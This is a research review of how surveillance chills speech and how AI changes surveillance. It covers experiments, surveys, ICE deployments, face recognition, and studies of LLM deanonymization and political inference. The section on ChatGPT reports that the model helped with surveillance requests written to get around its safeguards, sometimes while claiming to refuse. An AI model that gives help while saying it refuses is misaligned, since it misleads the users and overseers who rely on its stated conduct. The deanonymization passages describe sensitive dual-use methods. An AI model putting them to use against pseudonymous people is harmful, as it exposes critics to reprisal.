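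The effect depended on what people thought of surveillance. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, those who supported surveillance were more willing to speak when they believed they were in the majority and less willing when they believed they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern more weakly, and the two groups together made up most of the participants. This result fits conformity theory better than deterrence theory, because people who approve of surveillance presumably have little fear of punishment. But the sample was small, and participants only said whether they would comment on an invented post, rather than commenting under their own names.

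Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* reports a much larger experiment, conducted in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the government violently suppressed mass protests. Karpa recruited participants through social media advertisements and analysed 5,025 completed responses. One randomly chosen group read that the government could access information about their online activity. Another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a control group read only the standard instructions.

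Everyone then answered three sensitive questions about whether it was justified to join protests for political change, to help Russia avoid Western sanctions, and for Russia to invade Ukraine. A fourth question, about working more than 50 hours a week, was a placebo. People could answer "justified", "not justified" or "prefer not to answer", and Karpa counted the last option as self-censorship.

In the control group, about 31 percent of answers to the sensitive questions were "prefer not to answer". The surveillance reminder raised that share by 3.3 percentage points but had no effect on the placebo question, so the increase was not simply due to survey fatigue. Most of the effect came from the question about protest, where refusals rose by about 4 points. The effect was marginal for the invasion question and not statistically significant for the sanctions question.

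The reported standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is 0.9 points, which is about right for 15,075 unrelated answers. But 5,025 people gave three answers each, and someone who avoids one sensitive question probably avoids others. At the extreme, if each person treated all three questions alike, the standard error would be roughly 1.6 points. The effect would still be about twice that, so the main result looks fairly solid.

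The assurance of privacy had no detectable effect. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. In a shorter summary, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa adds that few people would believe a promise of encryption in a country whose government has intercepted encrypted traffic. The payment method may have made the promise even less believable, because participants received their fee through their phone numbers, and Kazakhs have to register their SIM cards with an identity document.

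The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among the third of participants who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa's explanation is that people who know more about politics know better which opinions are dangerous. Karpa acknowledges that people who followed only domestic media may instead have already been hiding their views, so the reminder had little left to suppress. The difference between the groups is less certain than the main effect because its standard error is about twice as large. Higher education, which should matter for the same reason as foreign media, made no significant difference.

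An experiment like this shows that a reminder can cause silence, but not how much silence existing surveillance causes. Everyone in the control group also lived in Kazakhstan and knew something about its government. If fear of surveillance already caused some of their refusals, the measured effect would not include them.

### What people say they would do

The largest estimates of chilling effects come from surveys. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) asked 1,212 American internet users in March 2014 how they would respond to several hypothetical situations. When asked to imagine knowing that the government was monitoring online activity, 62 percent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 78 percent said they would be more careful about what they searched for.

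Seventy-five percent of respondents said a personal legal threat over something they had posted would make them less likely to speak. Seeing a friend post about receiving a legal notice would make 76 percent more careful about what they said, compared with 78 percent for government surveillance and 61 percent for monitoring by an internet company. These results fit Penney's theory that personal threats have the strongest effect, and they suggest that fear can spread to people who have not been threatened themselves. However, 15 percent said that receiving a legal notice about something they had posted would make them more likely to post it again.

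These percentages measure how many participants said they would be less likely to speak, not how much less they would say. Someone who would drop one topic out of a hundred counts the same as someone who would never post again. The participants volunteered through a crowdsourcing service, so they may not represent Americans in general, and the survey took place while the Snowden disclosures were still in the news. People who had followed the disclosures closely were somewhat more likely to say that surveillance would affect them, but the association was weak.

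PEN America, an organisation of writers, surveyed its members in late 2013. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* notes that 28 percent of respondents said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. The survey asked about past conduct, and writers matter more to public debate than typical internet users do. However, writers who cared about surveillance were probably more likely to respond, and nobody checked their answers against what they had written.

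### People whom a state has watched

Interviews cannot measure what share of people are affected, but they reach people whom surveys and traffic data miss. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) held 32 interviews in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe with opposition politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and others who tried to hold their governments to account. All had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Stevens and colleagues analyse what appear to be the same 12 Zimbabwean interviews in more detail.

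Most of these people kept speaking but changed how they spoke. A Ugandan commentator who used to be direct on television now talked "in parables", because the station's owners were afraid too. Some people gave up an activity and let someone else take the risk. One well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets contained information from people in government, business and civil society who were afraid to share it themselves. Counting only the sources' own posts would make it look as if the information had disappeared.

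Surveillance also made people trust one another less. Interviewees in both countries suspected colleagues of being informers. One Zimbabwean activist had stopped organising large demonstrations and worked only with a small group of friends. The activist had also discovered that an intimate partner was a state agent. None of the other methods would detect this loss of trust, because it affects relationships between people.

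The main weakness of the interviews is that they cannot separate the effects of surveillance from those of violence. Interviewees feared abduction and torture, and several described arrests. Murray and colleagues argue that similar effects probably occur elsewhere to a different degree, and cite research on anti-fracking protests in Britain. That is plausible, but the interviews do not show how large the effects would be in a country where the likely penalty is dismissal or a lawsuit. The sample is also selective. Murray and colleagues looked for people whom the state had probably targeted, and the people most frightened by surveillance may have refused to take part. Stevens and colleagues report that several people they approached in Zimbabwe declined or did not reply.

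Historical records allow researchers to study much longer periods. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared parts of East Germany where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited more or fewer informers. They focused on places on either side of administrative borders to make the areas as similar as possible. Years after reunification, people in areas with a history of more informers trusted other people and institutions less. This is the strongest sign that surveillance can have lasting social effects, but it concerns decades of spying by a dictatorship and measures trust, which is only indirectly related to speaking out.

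| Study | People or data | Comparison | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marthews and Tucker, Google | 282 search terms, 11 countries | Before and after June 2013; sensitive and neutral terms | Sensitive searches fell about 4% (2014 version) or 10% (2015 version) | Size changed between versions; relative index only |
| Penney, Wikipedia | 48 articles, 32 months | Before and after June 2013 | Immediate drop of just under 20% or 30% | Lasting decline appears only without one article |
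| *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* | US web users, 30 weeks | Before and after June 2013 | Interest in privacy faded within weeks | Does not measure avoidance of sensitive topics |
| *Under Surveillance* | 255 Americans | Different messages about surveillance | Supporters of surveillance spoke less when in the minority | Small sample, fictional post |
| Karpa | 5,025 people in Kazakhstan | Random reminder, privacy assurance or neither | Reminder raised refusals by 3.3 points | Immediate reaction to one message |
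| Penney, survey | 1,212 US internet users | Several imaginary situations | 62% less likely to speak on some topics | Predictions, not conduct |
| PEN America | US writers | None | 28% said they had censored themselves | Self-selected, unverified |
| Murray and colleagues | 44 interviews, Uganda and Zimbabwe | None | Self-censorship, avoidance, lost trust | Cannot separate surveillance from violence |
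| Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch | Areas of former East Germany | More or fewer Stasi informers | Lower trust after reunification | Measures trust, not speech |

The results measure different things, so they do not form a range from 3 to 78 percent. Karpa counted additional refusals to answer a question, while Penney counted survey respondents who expected to change their behaviour at all, and the same population could produce both numbers.

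### The dispute over whether chilling effects matter

Some legal scholars doubt that surveillance has much effect on free societies. Penney's *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*, a post for Princeton University's technology policy centre, sets out their arguments and replies to them. Leslie Kendrick of the University of Virginia called the evidence for chilling effects "flimsy". Eric Posner of the University of Chicago pointed out that American political debate became livelier as surveillance expanded in the twelve years after 2001.

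Sklansky, of Stanford, made the broadest case against what he called the "stultification thesis", the idea that surveillance discourages independent thought, open debate and intimacy. If the thesis were true, he argued, people who grew up under constant digital monitoring would be cautious and conformist, but they share more about themselves than earlier generations did. Employees also continue to send emails that their employers can read.

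Penney replies that Posner and Sklansky expect surveillance to look like Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and so overlook smaller effects. The reply is correct but limited. Total political debate depends on elections, wars and new technology, and could double even if surveillance stopped some people from discussing some subjects. Workers who send hundreds of emails a day may still avoid sending one that criticises their manager. But the argument makes chilling effects harder to test for, since a critic of surveillance could always say that there would have been even more debate without it. Anyone who claims an effect too small to notice in public life also has to explain why it matters. Penney says that subtle effects may be just as worrying over the long term, which is possible but needs evidence.

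Kendrick and Sklansky complained about missing evidence in 2013 and 2014, before most of the studies in the table existed. Their complaint is weaker now, especially since Karpa's experiment. Tucker, who co-wrote the Google study, concludes in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2021) that mass digital surveillance has a "meaningful chilling effect" on searches and Wikipedia use.

An objection that has held up better is that people who say they value privacy often do little to protect it, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. According to *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Facebook reported that after the Snowden disclosures its users trusted it less but used it as often as before. This gap is a good reason to discount the 62 and 78 percent figures in Penney's survey. It does not affect the traffic studies or Karpa's result, which records what people did when they faced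 a question.

Kendrick also called reduced speech a "crude proxy" for chilling, and Stevens and colleagues use this criticism to argue for interviews. The Ugandan commentator who speaks in parables would not appear in any count of lost speech. Counting can also exaggerate the damage, as with the Zimbabweans who passed their information to someone better known.

People also hold back for reasons unrelated to the state. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, analysed 390 survey responses and 20 interviews with social media users. People who had larger audiences, posted less often and felt less support were less likely to express their opinions, and those who did often adjusted their views to what the group seemed to think. A researcher who asked the same people about surveillance might attribute their silence to the government when it came mostly from friends and strangers.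 Unlike random assignment, surveys and interviews do not guard against this mistake.

Surveillance probably has a real effect on what people say. Karpa's experiment is hard to explain otherwise, and the web traffic also suggests an effect. Sceptics have a stronger case when they question its size, because the best-controlled estimate is a few percentage points and comes from an authoritarian country.

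### Brief reactions and lasting change

Most of these studies observed people for a short time. Karpa's participants answered questions soon after reading the reminder, with no follow-up a week later. The Google data end in December 2013. Such results can show that people react to news of surveillance, but not that the reaction lasts.

There is reason to expect chilling effects to fade as people get used to surveillance. People who keep searching and posting without getting into trouble may conclude that the danger was small, and public interest in privacy faded within weeks in 2013. The main evidence against this is Penney's Wikipedia series, which covers 14 months after the disclosures but shows a lasting decline only when the Hamas article is excluded. If the effect depends on people thinking about surveillance, it should return with each new disclosure and fade in between.

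Interviewees in Uganda and Zimbabwe remained cautious because the danger continued. They described habits such as changing phone numbers, meeting only people they trusted and leaving social events without saying goodbye. Arrests and disappearances kept reminding them of the risk, so they had no period of safety in which to get used to surveillance. East Germans did have such a period after 1990, but their lower trust persisted. Lasting effects therefore seem most likely where surveillance has had visible consequences for people one knows, and least likely where people only read about it in the news.

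### Average effects and the people most likely to speak

An average increase in refusals doesn't show who stopped answering. In a group of 1,000 people like those in Karpa's experiment, a rise of 3.3 percentage points means about 33 more refusals to each question. The public would lose very little if those 33 people had nothing unusual to say, but the average would be the same if they included the only ten people in the group who knew about a serious danger.

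Karpa's results suggest that surveillance does not silence people at random, since those who followed foreign media reacted most to the reminder. Before the reminder, they were about 14 points less likely than others to refuse a sensitive question, adjusting for age, income and other differences. After it, they were still about 9 points less likely to refuse. The best-informed people therefore continued to say more than everyone else, so the data do not support Karpa's statement in the summary of the experiment that "the people who know the most say the least".

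This fits only part of the model of Daymude and colleagues, in which people with the most to say keep speaking under a uniform penalty. However, following foreign media is a measure of knowledge and only a weak measure of boldness. The Ugandan and Zimbabwean activists were both informed and bold, and they continued their work more cautiously and with fewer allies. Their experience suggests that surveillance may do less harm by silencing a committed critic than by frightening the people around the critic who would have supplied information or joined a demonstration.

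No study in the table sampled engineers at AI companies or the officials who buy AI systems. A reminder of surveillance might affect these groups more than it affected the average Kazakh, because they know more about what their employers can monitor and because far fewer people could be the source of anything they disclose anonymously. The effect could also be smaller, because confidentiality agreements may already have silenced most of the people a reminder would deter.

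## What AI changes about surveillance

Like Ball, an interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) sees analysis, not collection, as the main limit on surveillance, and AI helps most with analysis. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, suggests that the new tools may matter as much as the rise of unencrypted internet use did in the 1990s. The tools are easier to judge one at a time because they take different inputs and make different mistakes.

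### Reading messages instead of searching for words

A keyword search returns every message that contains a word on a list. The Homeland Security list behind the Google and Wikipedia studies included "agriculture", so a search using it would return farmers' messages. It would also miss anyone who planned a blockade in words that weren't on the list. A language model takes a message and a description of what the analyst is looking for, and returns a label, a score or a summary. It can recognise a paraphrase and can often distinguish a threat from a news report about one.

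Software that searches for posts matching an analyst's description still makes mistakes when the meaning depends on something outside the text, such as a private joke or a song lyric. The description can also be ambiguous. Two careful people could disagree about whether a post shows "extremist sympathies", but software given that description will apply one interpretation to millions of posts.

Much of the public evidence that AI surveillance is in use comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). *ICE Deploys AI to Watch What You Post Online* (Zhukova, 2025) reports a $5.7 million deal for software to monitor billions of social media posts. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes a contract with Hootsuite that also covers image recognition and historical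 data. According to *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (YAC News, 2026), ICE asked contractors to watch nine platforms in real time and log criticism every day. It then hired the company Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million. The request is good evidence of what ICE wanted, but weaker evidence of what Amivero does.

ICE also uses a language model to summarise tips from the public so that staff can find urgent ones faster, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory of AI uses. DHS does not class this use as "high-impact", a label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A bad summary could still influence whom agents visit.

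### What reading costs

Suppose an agency wants to examine a million messages. A person who reads 200 messages an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. If each message is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), a language model would process 100 million tokens, which would cost $100 to $1,000 at an assumed price of $1 to $10 per million tokens. Instructions and answers would add to the model's cost, but even if they tripled it, the person would still cost at least fifty times as much.

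The comparison changes once someone has to follow up the results. Suppose 1,000 of the messages are of interest, and the software finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It then produces 9,990 false alarms, so only about one in twelve flagged messages is of interest. Suppose also that investigating a message takes 15 minutes, and that a human reader would make no mistakes.

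| Method | Reading | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything and investigates the 1,000 real cases | $150,000 | $7,500 | $157,500 |
| Software reads everything; a person rereads the 10,890 flagged messages and investigates the 900 real cases | up to $1,000 | about $8,400 | about $9,400 |
| Software reads everything; a person investigates every flagged message | up to $1,000 | about $81,700 | about $82,700 |

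The software saves about 94 percent if staff can dismiss false alarms with a quick second look, but less than half if they have to investigate each one. In either case, the savings depend heavily on the model's error rate and very little on its price. An agency can avoid most of the follow-up cost by acting on flags without checking them, but the people wrongly flagged then bear the consequences.

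These inputs are invented, but ICE's $5.7 million deal allows a rough check. Spread over a billion posts, it comes to about half a cent per post, compared with 15 cents for the human reader in the example. The price covers more than reading, and the software may not run a language model on every post. At such a low price, an agency can expand its surveillance without replacing any human readers, because no one would have paid people to read most of these posts.

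### Identifying faces

A face-recognition system converts the face in a photograph into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for stored photographs and returns the most similar faces. The operator must set a threshold for how similar two faces have to be to count as a match. A looser threshold misses fewer people but produces more false matches.

The number of false matches in a face search grows with the size of the database. If the chance of a false match were one in a million for each comparison, a search of 100 million photographs would still produce about 100 false matches. Someone then has to rule them out, and they may look convincing because the software selected them for their similarity.

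ICE has put this technology on officers' phones. An officer can point the camera at a stranger or scan their fingerprints, and the app searches agency records for a match. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry in the inventory describes the purpose as confirming identities in the field when officers have limited information. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* cites a leaked email that told officers to use the app on people they could not identify.

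ICE and the US border agency have used the app Mobile Fortify to identify people since May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. In one immigration raid, the app misidentified the same woman twice, although ICE has called its results "definitive". One case cannot establish how often the app fails, but it does show that a match can be wrong. Leaving a phone at home no longer prevents an officer from learning a demonstrator's name.

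### Linking accounts and records to a person

Many people who criticise an employer or a government online use a pseudonym to protect themselves. An investigator could often identify them from details in their posts, but doing so took hours, so few people were worth the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests whether AI removes this protection.

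Researchers tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, named the wrong person in 25 cases, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

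Lermen and colleagues also built a system that can search much larger collections. A language model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as their job, interests and writing style. The system searches for profiles with similar clues, then a model reasons about the best candidates and estimates its confidence in the match. At a setting where 99 percent of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method. Most of the gain came from reasoning about the candidates, since search alone linked only 4.4 percent.

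The system performed much worse when it had less information. When the researchers tried to match accounts across Reddit communities about films, it found only 2.8 percent at the same level of accuracy. The Hacker News users were also unusually easy to identify because they had not hidden their identities. In a more realistic test using partly redacted interviews, the agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, although the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

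Lermen and colleagues expect their method to identify fewer people among those who protect their anonymity, but see no reason for it to make more wrong guesses. Its answers would still be less reliable. If the agent had correctly identified only 23 of the 338 people and named the wrong person in the same 25 cases, more than half of its answers would have been wrong. An employer looking for a leaker could narrow the search by starting from a list of its own staff, but a wrong answer could then get an innocent employee fired.

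*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage with a different kind of data. In the hardest version of a test based on Netflix film ratings, AI agents identified 79.2 percent of people, compared with 56.0 percent for a traditional matching method. In another test, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. An analyst using an agent for some other task could therefore expose someone by accident.

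Commercial records make identification even easier. US agencies can buy data about people's movements, web browsing and associations. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to surveil Americans. Civil liberties groups say the purchases violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but the government has argued that they are legal.

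Bulk data of this kind was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to New York Times reporting cited by The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law. It refused to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* notes that this data included location and browsing records. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

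### Inferring views and associations

Software can also guess things that people never wrote down. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two language models could tell Republicans from Democrats by reading posts from 3,511 users of a debating site and about 2,000 Reddit users. The study measured accuracy with an F1 score, which accounts for both wrong guesses and missed cases. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect system would score 1.

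From a single text, the better model, GPT-4o, scored only 0.647 on the debating site and 0.624 on Reddit. Combining its most confident predictions from a Reddit user's non-political posts raised the score to 0.799. Posts about religion revealed more about a user's politics than posts about sport or music, though names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla were also informative. People who avoid politics online may therefore still reveal their politics if they post often enough.

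The guesses in which the model stated the least confidence were close to random, while those in which it stated the most scored above 0.8. An analyst could use these ratings to discard weak guesses, but a careless one might record them all. The test was easier than real surveillance because every user belonged to one of two parties, and the split was almost even. Someone looking for a rare group, such as people planning civil disobedience, would get many more false alarms for each correct result. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better.

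Other researchers have similarly inferred personal characteristics. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports moderate to high accuracy from a username alone, because the models could look up the account. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) inferred age, income and occupation by combining clues across ordinary posts. Their system cites the posts behind each inference, and removing those posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random. The method could help people find and edit the few posts that reveal these characteristics, or help an analyst justify a suspicion.

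Governments used statistical inference for surveillance well before language models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* describes SKYNET, a US programme that analysed communication records from 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate who might have links to terrorism. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly flags behaviour considered a sign of instability, and the authorities have sometimes acted on uncertain results. Privacy International believes intelligence agencies can now probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. It has to infer this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements, because the agencies reveal little.

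### Answering questions across databases

Investigators used to combine phone, bank and location records by searching each database separately and matching the results by hand. A language model connected to all the databases could take a question in plain English and return a written answer or a list of names. This may be the biggest practical change, because it brings the other capabilities together and investigators need little training to use it.

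An AI system that combines records from different sources also combines their errors. If it confuses two people with the same name, one person's calls may appear beside another's bank transfers in a single, plausible summary. If it fails to find a record, the summary won't show that anything is missing. The analyst can catch such mistakes only by checking the original records, but Khan and colleagues note that most profiling systems based on language models give little indication of which posts led to a conclusion.

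Isenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search*, republished a report that DHS wanted AI-assisted search across billions of communication records. The system would combine live wiretaps, phone locations, emails and financial records. ICE said only one company could build it.

The tools ICE already uses are narrower, at least on paper. According to FedScoop, ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, uses AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS says the language model only finds and standardises addresses, and that officers check its output before they act. However, Tech Policy Press describes a tool in the inventory that draws on health department data and other government sources, and lets agents choose neighbourhoods to raid according to the density of the data. Even extracting addresses can therefore matter a great deal once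 an agency combines the results.

### How widely people use these tools

No one has a reliable count of AI surveillance worldwide. The DHS inventory is unusually detailed. It includes 35 law-enforcement uses that the department rated high-impact for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). They range from searching smartphones to analysing social media and are at different stages of deployment. An inventory records how many systems an agency has, but not how many people each one affects.

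Evidence from other countries is patchier. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) covers face recognition in Brazil, Israel, the occupied Palestinian territories and the United Kingdom, along with phone searches, spyware and social media monitoring elsewhere. Its cases are evidence that these practices occur in democracies as well as dictatorships, but they do not measure how common the practices are. Phone searches and spyware also do not necessarily involve AI.

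Building a surveillance system also takes less expertise than it used to. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* tested the public version of ChatGPT with 110 surveillance-related requests between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain requests and 40 of 55 requests written to get around its safeguards. It sometimes said it was refusing but gave detailed guidance anyway.

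The researchers chose and refined the requests themselves, so these figures do not show how often ChatGPT would help an ordinary user. Some of the requests could also have had innocent purposes, and an answer from ChatGPT is not a working surveillance system. In at least one documented case, however, people tried to build one. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China. Their users had sought help with code for a tool to find human rights demonstrations on social media and pass the results to Chinese authorities.

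### Whether people fear a machine more than a person

A machine can watch more people than a human can. It might frighten each of them less, because it does not gossip or think badly of anyone, or more, because it never gets tired and may misread what they do. Researchers have tested these possibilities mainly in workplaces and laboratories.

Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* describes a test of political behaviour. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities answered a paper questionnaire about an invented dispute, in which a university had moved students into a worse dormitory and refused to refund the price difference. The students in the dispute were considering a complaint to the Ministry of Education, and the questionnaire warned that those who took part could face interrogation and a mark on their record. One group of respondents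 then read that the university used informers, another that it used digital surveillance, and a control group that it did not know who was taking part.

The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about surveillance. The table gives the changes relative to the control group.

| Outcome | Informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10, average 6.1) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
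| Approval of the university, Xu's measure of legitimacy (0–10, average 5.2) | −1.4 | Fall not statistically significant |
| Willingness to join the online complaint (1–4, average 2.3) | Fall not statistically significant | −0.28 |
| Expected share of other students joining (average 43.7%) | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Digital surveillance discouraged participation and did less damage to trust and to the university's standing than informers did. The evidence that informers discouraged participation is weaker, since the effect was significant only in an alternative analysis. Xu suggests this is because the protest took place online, where informers might not see who joined.

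Further analysis suggested that both kinds of surveillance discouraged students mainly by making them expect fewer others to join, rather than by reducing trust. A person who is not afraid may still stay away from a protest that seems likely to fail, a motive that the model of Daymude and colleagues leaves out. But Xu did not randomly vary what students believed about others, so this explanation is less certain than the effects in the table.

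Besides changing who was watching, the informer scenario emphasised betrayal and personal reward. Learning that fellow students are informing would also naturally reduce trust in them. The experiment therefore compares two systems of surveillance better than it compares a human and a machine doing the same job. Students also reported what they would do, not what they did.

Xu found a similar pattern in a national survey of nearly 11,000 people. The survey was under way in August 2015 when explosions killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin, and online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold immediately afterwards. People who answered after the explosions had less confidence in free speech and in petitioning the government than those who answered before, but they trusted one another just as much. The disaster itself may have reduced their confidence, although people in provinces with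 more surveillance capacity also felt less secure about speaking. In East Germany, by contrast, areas that had more Stasi informers were left with lasting distrust. If the difference is real, AI surveillance could discourage protest without leaving the same suspicion between neighbours.

Experiments outside politics are harder to reconcile. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about negative judgements. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found the opposite in four experiments. In one of them, 157 students thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. The feed was a video-call account the researchers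 had set up. When the students gave feedback, 30.9 percent of those who believed AI was watching criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6 percent of those with a human monitor. The first group also produced fewer ideas, 6.1 on average against 8.4.

A chilling effect would explain why students produced fewer ideas under AI surveillance, but it should also have made them complain less, and they complained more. This may be because criticising an AI seemed less rude than criticising a person, and neither group risked a penalty. A repeat of the experiment with better controls found smaller differences in both ideas and complaints. Students' feeling that they had less autonomy helped to explain why they complained more but not why they produced fewer ideas, which remains unclear.

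The purpose of the monitoring may explain part of the disagreement. In Schlund and Zitek's final experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human when the aim was to evaluate them, but not when the aim was to help them improve. Surveillance of critics is much closer to evaluation than to coaching, so the more negative result is probably the better guide. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) argues that online workers' responses depend heavily on whether surveillance strips their behaviour of its context. Someone whose joke could be recorded as a threat has a similar reason to object.

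A later experiment tested whether it matters if people know the rules the machine follows. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) asked 170 German students to draw a numbered card in private and report the number. Almost everyone drew a 2, and reporting a 6 could triple a prize of 30 euros. A person or a computer might then check the winner's card, with the same chance of a penalty. When students knew how the checks worked, those who lied exaggerated by about the same amount under both. When the rules were secret, 47.4 percent of those with a computer checker reported a 6, compared with 20.9 percent of those with a human one.

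Secret rules did not significantly change how many students lied, and those who lied to the computer tended to lie as much as they could. This fits poorly with the idea that uncertainty about surveillance makes people more cautious. But cheating for money in a laboratory is a poor proxy for lawful criticism, and students who got caught lost only part of a prize.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that devices have a weaker effect. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour in front of video cameras, but less often than in front of a human observer. But cameras do not analyse what they record, and people may react differently once they know that software will. These experiments do not support a general rule about whether machines or humans chill people more. Xu's experiment is the closest to political speech, and it suggests that digital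 surveillance can discourage participation at least as well as informers can.

### Surveillance that nobody notices

All these participants knew or believed that someone or something might be watching. Secret surveillance cannot deter people in this way. Wikipedia readers, for example, had no reason to react to PRISM until they learned of it.

Deterrence depends on how likely people think an authority is to identify them, while pre-emption depends on how likely it actually is to do so. An authority can therefore deter people by bluffing about its ability to identify them. Secret AI monitoring improves that ability without people knowing, so the police can detain likely protesters in advance, as Moscow residents reported, without having frightened anyone first.

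Ball imagines a more elaborate version, in which AI-run accounts build up convincing histories, join private protest groups and report where their members plan to meet. Ball argues that existing models could do this. Human informers always could, but each had to spend months gaining the trust of one group. Software could try to join hundreds of groups at once, and it would not matter much if most of the attempts failed.

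Pre-emption also requires predicting what someone will do, which is harder than identifying who wrote a message. An authority that acts early will stop some people who never intended to do anything. Their innocence may be impossible to prove, because the authority acted before its prediction could be tested.

An authority has reason to advertise its surveillance when it wants to deter people, and to hide it when it wants to stop them before they act. Surveillance is hard to keep secret, because each unexplained arrest gives other people reason to suspect that someone is watching. Reporting can also alert them. Coverage of ICE's request for daily logs of criticism lets the public object, but it may also frighten critics who would not otherwise have known about the request.

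## Effects on protest and public criticism

The students in Xu's experiment reported only what they would do. Police in Chinese cities have bought face recognition since at least 2013, so researchers can study actual behaviour there by counting the protests that followed. Unlike most research on chilling effects, these studies involve AI directly. The American evidence comes mainly from two lawsuits and concerns people who say they stopped posting, marching or organising after the government threatened noncitizens with deportation.

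### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition helps the Chinese authorities control unrest. They took 9,267 cases of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They then searched almost three million government purchasing contracts for the names of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts from police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

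"Unrest" in this study includes more than protests. The average prefecture, usually a city and its surrounding area, had 2.4 events per quarter, and only about one in four were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as threats to boycott. Censorship could distort the counts, but Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally don't suppress news of local unrest, and the study's counts were close to those from Radio Free Asia.

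Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure. If police buy it where people protest, places with more face recognition will also tend to have more protests, and a simple comparison could suggest that the technology causes unrest.

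Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem, since police purchases do not cause thunderstorms. From 18 weather measures and their combinations, a statistical procedure selected those that best predicted unrest. Weather predicted little on its own. It was useful mainly in combination with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day, and the top predictor was thunder on such a day. In effect, when there is trouble in several cities, local weather helps to determine whether it also breaks out in this one. The researchers called the resulting forecast "conducive weather" and asked whether it led to less unrest where police already had more face recognition:

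unrest = β₁ × (past purchases) + β₂ × (conducive weather) + β₃ × (conducive weather × past purchases) + controls + error

The controls account for lasting differences between prefectures, nationwide changes over time, and local conditions such as income. β₂ is the effect of conducive weather where police have an average amount of face recognition, and β₃ is how much that effect changes where they have more.

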